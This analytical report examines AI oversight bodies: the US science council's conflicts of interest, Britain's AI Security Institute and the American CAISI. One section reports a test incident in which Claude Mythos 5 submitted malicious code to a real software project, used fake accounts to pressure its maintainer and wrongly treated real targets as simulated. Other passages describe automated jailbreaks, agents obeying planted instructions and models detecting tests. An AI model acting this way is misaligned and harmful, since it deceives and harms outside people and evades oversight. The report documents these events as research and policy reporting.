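The evidence the council sees matters as much as the drafting. Under agreements with the companies, the Commerce Department already reviews new models before release, including top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. If the council's staff had those results, they would not have to rely on what the companies chose to send. The results would come from CAISI, an institute whose officials now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News.

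### What the members know, and what they could lose

The members understand the AI supply chain very well. Huang, Su, Dell and Ellison know who is buying chips, how many, and when the next data centres will open, which is good evidence of how soon more capable models will arrive and who could build them. In 2017, JASON's professors described how networks improve with size but did not foresee that companies would buy processors by the tens of thousands. A panel that included Huang would have been less likely to miss that. Brin has also worked on Google's Gemini models himself in recent years.

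They know much less about the other subjects in the mandate. When Trump named the members, the evolutionary biologist Vaughan Cooper, of the University of Pittsburgh, complained that there was "not a single biologist" among them. He was thinking of competition in biotechnology, but the gap matters more now that the council has to judge whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Friedberg, with his background in farm technology, probably comes closest to having that expertise. None of the 13 is known for research on AI safety either. They could borrow some of the many experts at their companies, but those experts would bring their employers' interests with them.

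Nearly all the members would lose money if the government slowed AI down. Meta and Google would sell less AI, Nvidia and AMD fewer chips, Dell fewer servers, and Oklo less power to data centres. A false alarm would therefore cost the members far more than it costs most people, and the threshold formula implies that they will want stronger proof before calling a danger serious.

Their interests diverge on narrower questions, partly because several leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon) have no seat. A finding that OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to contain their agents would hurt two of Google's and Meta's main rivals, and a rule requiring prompt reports of such failures would cost a chip maker almost nothing. Compulsory testing before release would be a small expense for Meta but a large one for a start-up that Andreessen has funded. Andreessen and Huang have both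 championed open models, which anybody can download and run. Strict standards of "model control" would count heavily against open models, since a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied.

Some members' companies compete with the missing companies but also have a financial interest in them. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, Google part-owns Anthropic, Oracle depends on OpenAI as a customer, and Andreessen's firm has shares in OpenAI. These members would lose something if the council called either company reckless. So the council will probably be least reliable on whether development is going too fast, where all its members lean the same way, and more reliable on security and incident reporting, where they don't.

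Conflict-of-interest law could push the council towards a broad report that names no company and sets no threshold. If its members serve as special government employees, they can probably discuss general AI policy without recusing themselves. But a recommendation aimed only at frontier developers would affect a distinct class of a few companies, and Zuckerberg or Brin would probably need a waiver to work on it, because the standing exemption does not cover shares.

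As in Crawford and Sobel's model, a warning from this council would be more informative than reassurance. Twelve business leaders and a physicist, under a co-chair who has spoken of panic, would conclude that developers can't reliably control their models only if the evidence was hard to ignore. A finding that the danger is small may well be right, but someone who knew only the council's membership would have expected it.

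### The Homeland Security board of 2024

The Biden administration had tried a different mix of members. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, pipelines and airports. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members in April 2024.

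| Background | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Huang, Su |
| Other companies | 3 | The heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman |
| Civil rights, policy and other non-profit groups | 5 | Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
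| Universities | 1 | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford |
| Government | 3 | The governor of Maryland |

Critics called this putting foxes in charge of the henhouse. Mayorkas replied that the executives understood that the board's mission was not business development. Others objected that nobody on the board spoke for developers of open models. Mayorkas had deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta and Elon Musk. The law that created his department lets the secretary exempt its advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the board did not have to meet the Act's balance requirement. Even so, its membership was much better balanced than that of the council, which does have to meet the requirement.

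In November 2024 the department published the board's main product, a framework that divides responsibility for safe AI among cloud and chip companies, model developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It recommends that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, bias and possible failures, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft thus endorsed outside scrutiny of their own products. But the framework was voluntary and did not estimate how likely or severe any of the dangers were, so it offers little basis for comparing the board's judgment with anyone else's.

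Nobody had time to find out whether companies would follow it. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees the same day, citing a misuse of resources. Of the board's 22 members, only Huang and Su now sit on the science council.

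## Can an in-house institute hire experts from AI companies and stay independent of them?

The executives on the president's science council keep their jobs and shares while they advise the White House. Britain instead hires people from AI companies into government, usually for much less money, to test the companies' unreleased models. Its AI Security Institute has several times embarrassed companies that its leaders used to work for, so hiring from industry seems to have done less harm than critics predicted in 2023. The bigger problems are that the institute has no legal right to see a model before release and that ministers decide what it studies.

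### Money and people

The British government announced a £100 million task force on AI models in April 2023. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and they told him that the pace of development surprised even them. The task force had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, and in November Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to the May meeting, so the companies helped form the government's idea of the danger before the government had many people who could check their claims.

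The government had almost no experts of its own at the start. In September, officials said the new researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, ten times the total 11 weeks earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. That implies about five years beforehand, or roughly one researcher. The recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

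By May 2024 the AI Security Institute, as it is now called, had hired more than 30 technical researchers. It now counts over 100, although The New York Times put its entire staff at about 100 in May 2026. By that month its government funding had reached £360 million, while the American institute was due to receive about $10 million for the year. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

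Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year. Many left multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty". People who give up that much money to look for faults in AI models are unlikely to be typical AI company employees, and are probably more likely than most to think the technology dangerous. The lower pay may therefore reduce the risk of capture by industry but make staff more likely to share one outlook.

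Even so, the senior staff have close ties to the companies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, long its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. The institute's leaders have equally visible ties to government. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By November the directors were Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. Both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

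Much less is known about where staff go when they leave. The government does not appear to publish how many return to AI companies, which would be the most direct check on whether staff are lenient toward future employers. The phrase "tour of duty" suggests that many expect to go back.

### The first board, and Hogarth's shares

In September 2023 the task force named seven members of an outside advisory board.

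| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| National security officials | Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser; Alex van Sommeren, chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capitalist |
| University research | Yoshua Bengio |
| Non-profit AI safety research | Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI |
| Start-up investment | Matt Clifford, also Sunak's representative for the coming AI summit |
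| Medicine | Helen Stokes-Lampard, chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |

Security officials were already the largest group 17 months before ministers put "Security" in the institute's name. Nobody came from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil liberties organisation. The Trades Union Congress started its own AI task force that same week.

The chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion soon. New shares issued in between would have diluted his stake had he kept it.

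Selling the shares ended Hogarth's financial interest in that company. For everything else, the government said in October 2023 that he and his department were responsible for identifying and addressing any real or perceived conflict. That seems to let them decide when he should recuse himself, which appears looser than the American criminal law on conflicts of interest.

The Citizens, a British journalism non-profit, published the fullest criticism of the task force that autumn. It called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest" and gave four main examples:

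- Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021.
- Clifford's investment firm had raised £130 million from backers who included two founders of DeepMind.
- Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, had received about $10 million from Google since 2016.
- David Krueger, a Cambridge academic advising the task force, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and often gives high priority to preventing human extinction.

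The Citizens argued that big technology companies gain from talk of a distant apocalypse because it draws attention away from the harm they do now and helps them shut out smaller competitors.

The task force had written that all appointments would follow the normal conflicts policy of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and that members would be subject to the usual rules on jobs taken afterwards. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reports that DSIT did not respond when journalists asked what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

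Some of these examples are much stronger than others. Google's money went to a large research institute, so we can infer little from it about Bengio, who had signed the statement on extinction risk that spring. The question about Christiano's shares was fair, and officials could have answered it in a sentence. The Citizens' wider theory is that worry about catastrophe serves the companies. If so, a body full of worried people should judge the companies' products leniently.

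### Access without a legal right

The institute depends on companies to let it test a model before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to compel them and that only legislation would change this. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

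DSIT has signed memoranda of understanding with three companies. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for three years, gives the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has weaker wording: cooperation "may include" a programme for sharing technical information. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* continues an existing research partnership. The OpenAI and DeepMind texts state that they are voluntary and not legally binding.

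All three agreements also cover business between the company and the government:

| Company | Date | What else the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | AI tools to help citizens use government services online |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | AI in government departments, and possible investment in British data centres |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | A version of Gemini for government, another based on England's national curriculum, and automated laboratories |

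The department that runs the institute is therefore also a potential customer of the companies the institute tests, and it promotes their investment in Britain. The DeepMind memorandum provides that taking part will not help or hurt the company in bidding for contracts. That protects other bidders, but it does not protect the institute's testers from pressure when their minister hopes the company will invest in a data centre.

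Neither the OpenAI nor the DeepMind memorandum has a clause letting the company review or block the institute's findings. The detailed terms on which companies hand over unreleased models do not appear to be public, so they could include a right of review. Testers send the companies the weaknesses they find, and the companies try to fix them and report back. The institute also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the institute would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

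The AI Security Institute says that companies have given it nonpublic tools and details of safeguards in return, but not information about how they train their leading models.

### What dependence could do to its judgments

A company that can refuse to hand over its next model can influence what the institute publishes without a formal veto. Suppose the institute expects to test a company's next ten models, and publishing a harsh finding carries a 20 per cent risk of losing access to all of them. On average, publishing would lose the institute two models' worth of testing. Officials who cared only about public safety might sensibly withhold the finding or soften its wording if they thought publishing it in full was worth less than that. Outsiders could not tell this from capture, and the public would learn no more than if the institute had been captured.

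Dependence on companies can also affect which models the institute sees. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found that evaluations were voluntary and at companies' discretion, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access. An institute that tests the cooperative companies most thoroughly will find most faults in their models, which penalizes those companies for cooperating.

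Joint work with companies is a subtler problem for independence. In December 2025 the institute began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications (AI Security Institute, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*). People who write papers together come to trust one another, which is similar to what Kwak described among bank regulators. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to supply up to £200 million in resources for a separate government laboratory on biosecurity (EconoTimes, *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026).

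The institute has some leverage of its own. It gives companies expert testing and warns them about weaknesses before criminals find them. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it as any customer can, and it can download open models as anybody can. Without early access, it loses time and the versions with their safeguards switched off.

The most serious interruption so far came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and quoted an official's explanation that "they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according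 to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri said the interruption lasted 17 days. A British law compelling access might not have prevented the interruption, since the companies, their staff and most of their computers are in the United States.

### Findings the companies did not want

Alarming findings can suit the company whose model is being tested. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public, saying that it might find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. The institute, the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, published its own findings six days later. It also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20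 hours. These results are a weak test of the institute's independence because they supported Anthropic's claims and advertised its model's abilities.

Findings about safeguards are a better test, because every company tells its customers that its safeguards work. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In one session that The New York Times watched, four testers asked a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of variations, and it eventually answered in detail. Breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours. The institute also credits companies when they improve. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported that finding a general way round the safeguards took minutes on one generation of models and several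 hours on the next.

In July 2026 the institute criticized the way companies measure danger. Testers can let a model make a few attempts at a hacking task or pay for many, and a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a large one. The institute warned that low-budget tests could therefore lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). One of Wei's interviewees said companies prefer to argue over technical details like these. The institute could take part in that argument because its staff run such tests themselves.

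The AI Security Institute has also become more willing to identify the models it tests. In 2024 it published results for four models from major companies without naming them. In August 2026 it named the two models that had misbehaved in its own laboratory.

### The test that went wrong

On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff had been giving AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. They had left the internet connected and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do at their most capable. In ten of the 122 runs, which covered several models, an agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, and published an account a week later.

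Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of 19 such actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic counts nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21 per cent. If those 43 are among the 122, one of the other models' 79 runs was affected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. The person did not accept it, and the institute has found no evidence of harm.

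The institute then tried to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise as a simulation and separately asked the models whether particular actions were allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less marked results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. This advice is inconvenient for every developer, because the easiest way to excuse such behaviour is to say that the model thought it was being tested.

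Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. It called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and also pointed out that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models had been off. The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models were better at recognising tests. The first explanation would suit Anthropic. The institute had observed that newer Claude models attacked less, but also stated more often that they were in a test.

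The institute had reason to blame Anthropic's model, which would make the institute look less careless, and Anthropic had reason to blame the institute's test, which would make its model look less dangerous. Yet each admitted something against its own interest. The institute conceded in August that its design choices had to some degree "enabled the behaviour", and it has since tightened its security and monitoring (AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)). An institute captured by the company would have had good reason to present the episode as a technical fault in a test and avoid implicating the company's model.

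This record is hard to reconcile with the prediction that worried experts who had worked in the industry would protect the companies. It doesn't rule out milder favours, because outsiders don't know which findings the institute kept private. As MLex's summary of a July 2026 Ada Lovelace Institute report notes, the testers have first-rate technical skills, but they rely on voluntary cooperation, and no regulator has to act on what they find.

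### One circle of researchers

The Citizens' other complaint has held up better. If most of the staff come from the same few laboratories and safety groups, they may all overrate the risk of catastrophe and underrate everyday harms such as biased hiring software, workplace surveillance or false arrests. Hiring more people from the same places would not correct this.

The early hiring fits this description, and so does the choice of topics, mainly cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that escape control. The specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament were much more worried than the superforecasters, and an institute staffed by such people would probably be more worried too.

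The institute seldom states odds, though, so it is hard to catch it overrating a risk. It measures what a model can do. A chatbot that gives a recipe for a weapon has failed a test of its safeguards, but the test doesn't show that a reader could follow the recipe, or that anyone able to follow it would want to. A worried reader and a sceptic can accept the same result and still disagree about how likely harm is. If staff have a bias, it will show mostly in what they choose to test.

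The AI Security Institute has chosen a wider range of subjects than critics expected. "Societal impacts" was on its list of testing areas from the start. In December 2025 *Science* published the institute's study of political persuasion, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, a harm to ordinary voters from products already on sale. The institute's partnership with DeepMind also covers AI's effect on the economy.

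Events have also supported, on one point, the people who worried about distant dangers. AI-assisted hacking could seem like such a danger in 2023, but it is now a routine concern of governments. Nothing comparable has happened with biological weapons, so the institute's priorities there still rest on judgment.

Another reason most everyday harms fall outside the institute's work is that the government gave responsibility for them to others. Ministers told Parliament in 2025 that data protection, competition and equality law already cover these harms, and that the institute is for the most serious emerging risks (Parallel Parliament). Adding a few experts on discrimination to the staff would not change the institute's remit.

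### A new name from the minister

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that "Both AI safety and security are in scope." On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

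Kyle also gave an economic reason, describing the changes as "helping us to unleash AI", according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from ADS, the defence industry's trade body. The government had published a plan for growth through AI a few weeks before. Kyle signed the memorandum with Anthropic the day before the renaming, and DSIT published it on the day of the renaming. The timing may only reflect a shared press schedule, but the minister who hoped for investment also controlled the testers.

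The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It saw the government turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, where the models' own weaknesses could threaten national security.

The institute's work changed less than its name did. It went on to publish the persuasion study and investigate whether models obey their instructions, neither of which is security in the narrow sense. Bias had never been its main subject. Kyle's list even added some everyday harms, such as fraud and child abuse, which hurt far more people today than engineered viruses do. But a minister had changed the institute's remit in a single speech, without a vote in Parliament, and no AI company has publicly done anything similar.

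The institute's links with politicians have since grown closer. In 2026 it told job applicants that it had "direct lines to No. 10" (AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*). Leung advised the prime minister, Keir Starmer, while she was chief technology officer. In September, under his successor, Andy Burnham, she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI task force on the same day (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). These links get test results to people who can act on them faster than a panel of part-time outsiders could. But one of the people responsible for the institute's findings now also helps to make the policy that those findings might undermine.

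## What happens to an in-house institute when the government controls its findings?

British ministers have changed their institute's name and remit, but it still publishes unwelcome findings about the leading American models. Its American counterpart, now called CAISI, is funded by Congress rather than AI companies, but in June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews. Since then it appears to have published evaluations only of Chinese models. Its measurements look sound, but politicians have a large say in which ones are published.

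### Three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. That August, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to work with the institute on testing.

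In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the change "more than cosmetic" because the emphasis moved from safety to standards and innovation. The institute was renamed again in autumn 2026, after the White House had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. This later change looks cosmetic, since the institute had much the same mission under its second name.

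NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the institute's mission, which includes serving as the industry's main point of contact in the government. The institute runs unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, compares American systems with those of "adversary" countries, and looks for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments and help secure American dominance of international standards.

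These jobs conflict, because an office that argues abroad against regulating American AI has a reason to find American AI safe, even if no company pays it. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The word "demonstrable" also raises the standard of proof, since it favours harms that a tester can already produce in a laboratory.

### About 30 people

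The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million by including a $10 million government loan spread over two years, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff, according to Transformer, which would put the American staff at around 30.

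Transformer reports that many people think the institute has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who sat on the British task force's first advisory board.

But the institute's 30 people cannot build every test they need, so they also use other organisations' work. When they evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, they used nine sets of test problems (benchmarks), two of which they had developed. One of those two took its hacking problems from an Arizona State University platform. The software that ran the models through long tasks came from the British institute. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to become guest researchers and invites non-profit organisations to collaborate.

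Another of the nine benchmarks, a set of hard science problems, came from OpenAI, whose own models were in the comparison. This probably didn't tilt the result, since DeepSeek's model scored 74 per cent on it, level with OpenAI's smaller model and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The institute depends more on the companies' goodwill than on their benchmarks, because American developers decide whether it sees a model before release.

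### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the institute, then dropped him within days. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports the department's account that it picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. But MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, and Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his ties to the company. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to agree that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose.

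It was fair to ask about Burns's old job at Anthropic, because the institute tests the company's models and he might have had to recuse himself from a good part of its work. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts mentions that as a problem. Christiano, who also came from OpenAI, kept his post. A month earlier the president had appointed the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, who still run their companies, to his science council. The objection therefore seems to have been to Anthropic rather than to industry ties in general. If objections depend on which company is out of favour rather than on a conflict-of-interest rule, future candidates cannot predict whether their former employers will count against them.

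Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Fall resigned in July after about three months, and nobody had given a reason when Collins reported it in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, has been acting director since, and the institute still had no permanent head in early November. An acting director with another full-time job is badly placed to fight for a report that the White House does not want.

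### What the evaluations found

The institute's record of published evaluations divides neatly by date.

| Published | Model | What the institute reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Results of tests before release, run jointly with the British institute |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | The same, covering biology, hacking, and software and AI development |
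| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models (China) | Behind American models on performance, cost and security |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI, China) | The best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones; heavily censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| Summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | The best openly downloadable model at hacking, as of June |
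| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | Well behind American models at hacking, with weak safeguards; joint with the British institute |

The first two reports, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and their o1 report (2024), evaluated American models. Every later report evaluates a Chinese model and uses American models for comparison. By the halt of June 2026, there had already been no new report on an American model for about a year and a half.

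President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the institute to evaluate Chinese models. In response, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work, for example by sending fraudulent emails.

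Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests supported the first claim on most measures. The second is a recommendation that goes well beyond the evidence, because a company could download a DeepSeek model and add its own safeguards.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro best shows what a government gains from having its own testers. DeepSeek reported that its model was roughly level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at eight months. CAISI's staff had committed to nine benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them were not public, so developers were unlikely to have trained on them.

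To combine the scores, they used a simple form of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, weighting hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. On the published scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 per cent chance.

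The equal weights are a judgment that affects the size of the gap. In mathematics the Chinese model was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every test, while in hacking it solved 32 per cent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. A panel that cared mainly about mathematics would have reported a much smaller gap. But the staff disclosed the weights, and they also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which did not help the secretary's case. The staff seem to have worked honestly, though somebody else chose the question.

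### The halt

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of that story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The reported reason was growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The institute was to keep testing models internally.

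The security argument has some merit. If a public table shows which model is best at breaking into networks, criminals will know which one to use, and details of a failed safeguard could help them defeat it. The British institute keeps much of its work private for similar reasons.

But the reports published after the halt do not fit the explanation that such scores were too dangerous to publish. On 23 July, CAISI and its British partner, UK AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the Chinese model never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

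The report concludes from these numbers that America is comfortably ahead of its competitors, with the caveat that the simulated network had no defenders. The same numbers can also be read as a sign of danger, because they show that the most capable automated hackers in the world are American.

The testers also treated safeguards unevenly. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which is standard practice, but left readers to assume that those safeguards work. They did report that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model, failed to stop it from attempting attacks. Readers learned nothing about the American safeguards, in which the British institute has found major gaps every time it has looked.

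A government can mislead without falsifying results by choosing which tests to publish, just as a company can by choosing which to show a panel. The public cannot treat the institute's silence about a model as bad news, because the institute is silent about every American model.

The Action Plan told the institute to study, and publish as appropriate, how far Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line. In December 2025, the CAISI evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking reported that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 contain no such results, although a White House that published whatever embarrassed China would have wanted them. Perhaps a small staff left them out because it was in a hurry.

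The institute can still publish advice on how to measure the dangers of AI, but not its own measurements of American models. NIST lists new guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and on 24 November the institute asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system, for instance in making a weapon.

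### A classified replacement

The June order gave the sensitive work to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rather than the institute. They are to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. Models above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned work the institute was already doing to a new group.

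The NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does, and its staff can see classified evidence. But its director has a leading role in setting the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes borrowing assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, while leaving the final decision to the agencies.

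In August, sources told The Daily Signal that the government would not share its testing framework with the public, partly for security reasons and partly because the document was still changing. The non-profit Protect Democracy filed a records request and a lawsuit. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly".

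Politicians from both parties complained. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the institute resume publishing as far as possible. He praised its reports on Chinese models and said that open findings help the whole research field. In August, Senator Warner's office announced a letter from five Democratic senators about the secret standards (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Nine days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, the blocked reports and the disappearance of a web page about the institute's testing agreements with companies. Transformer had identified those companies as xAI, Google and Microsoft.

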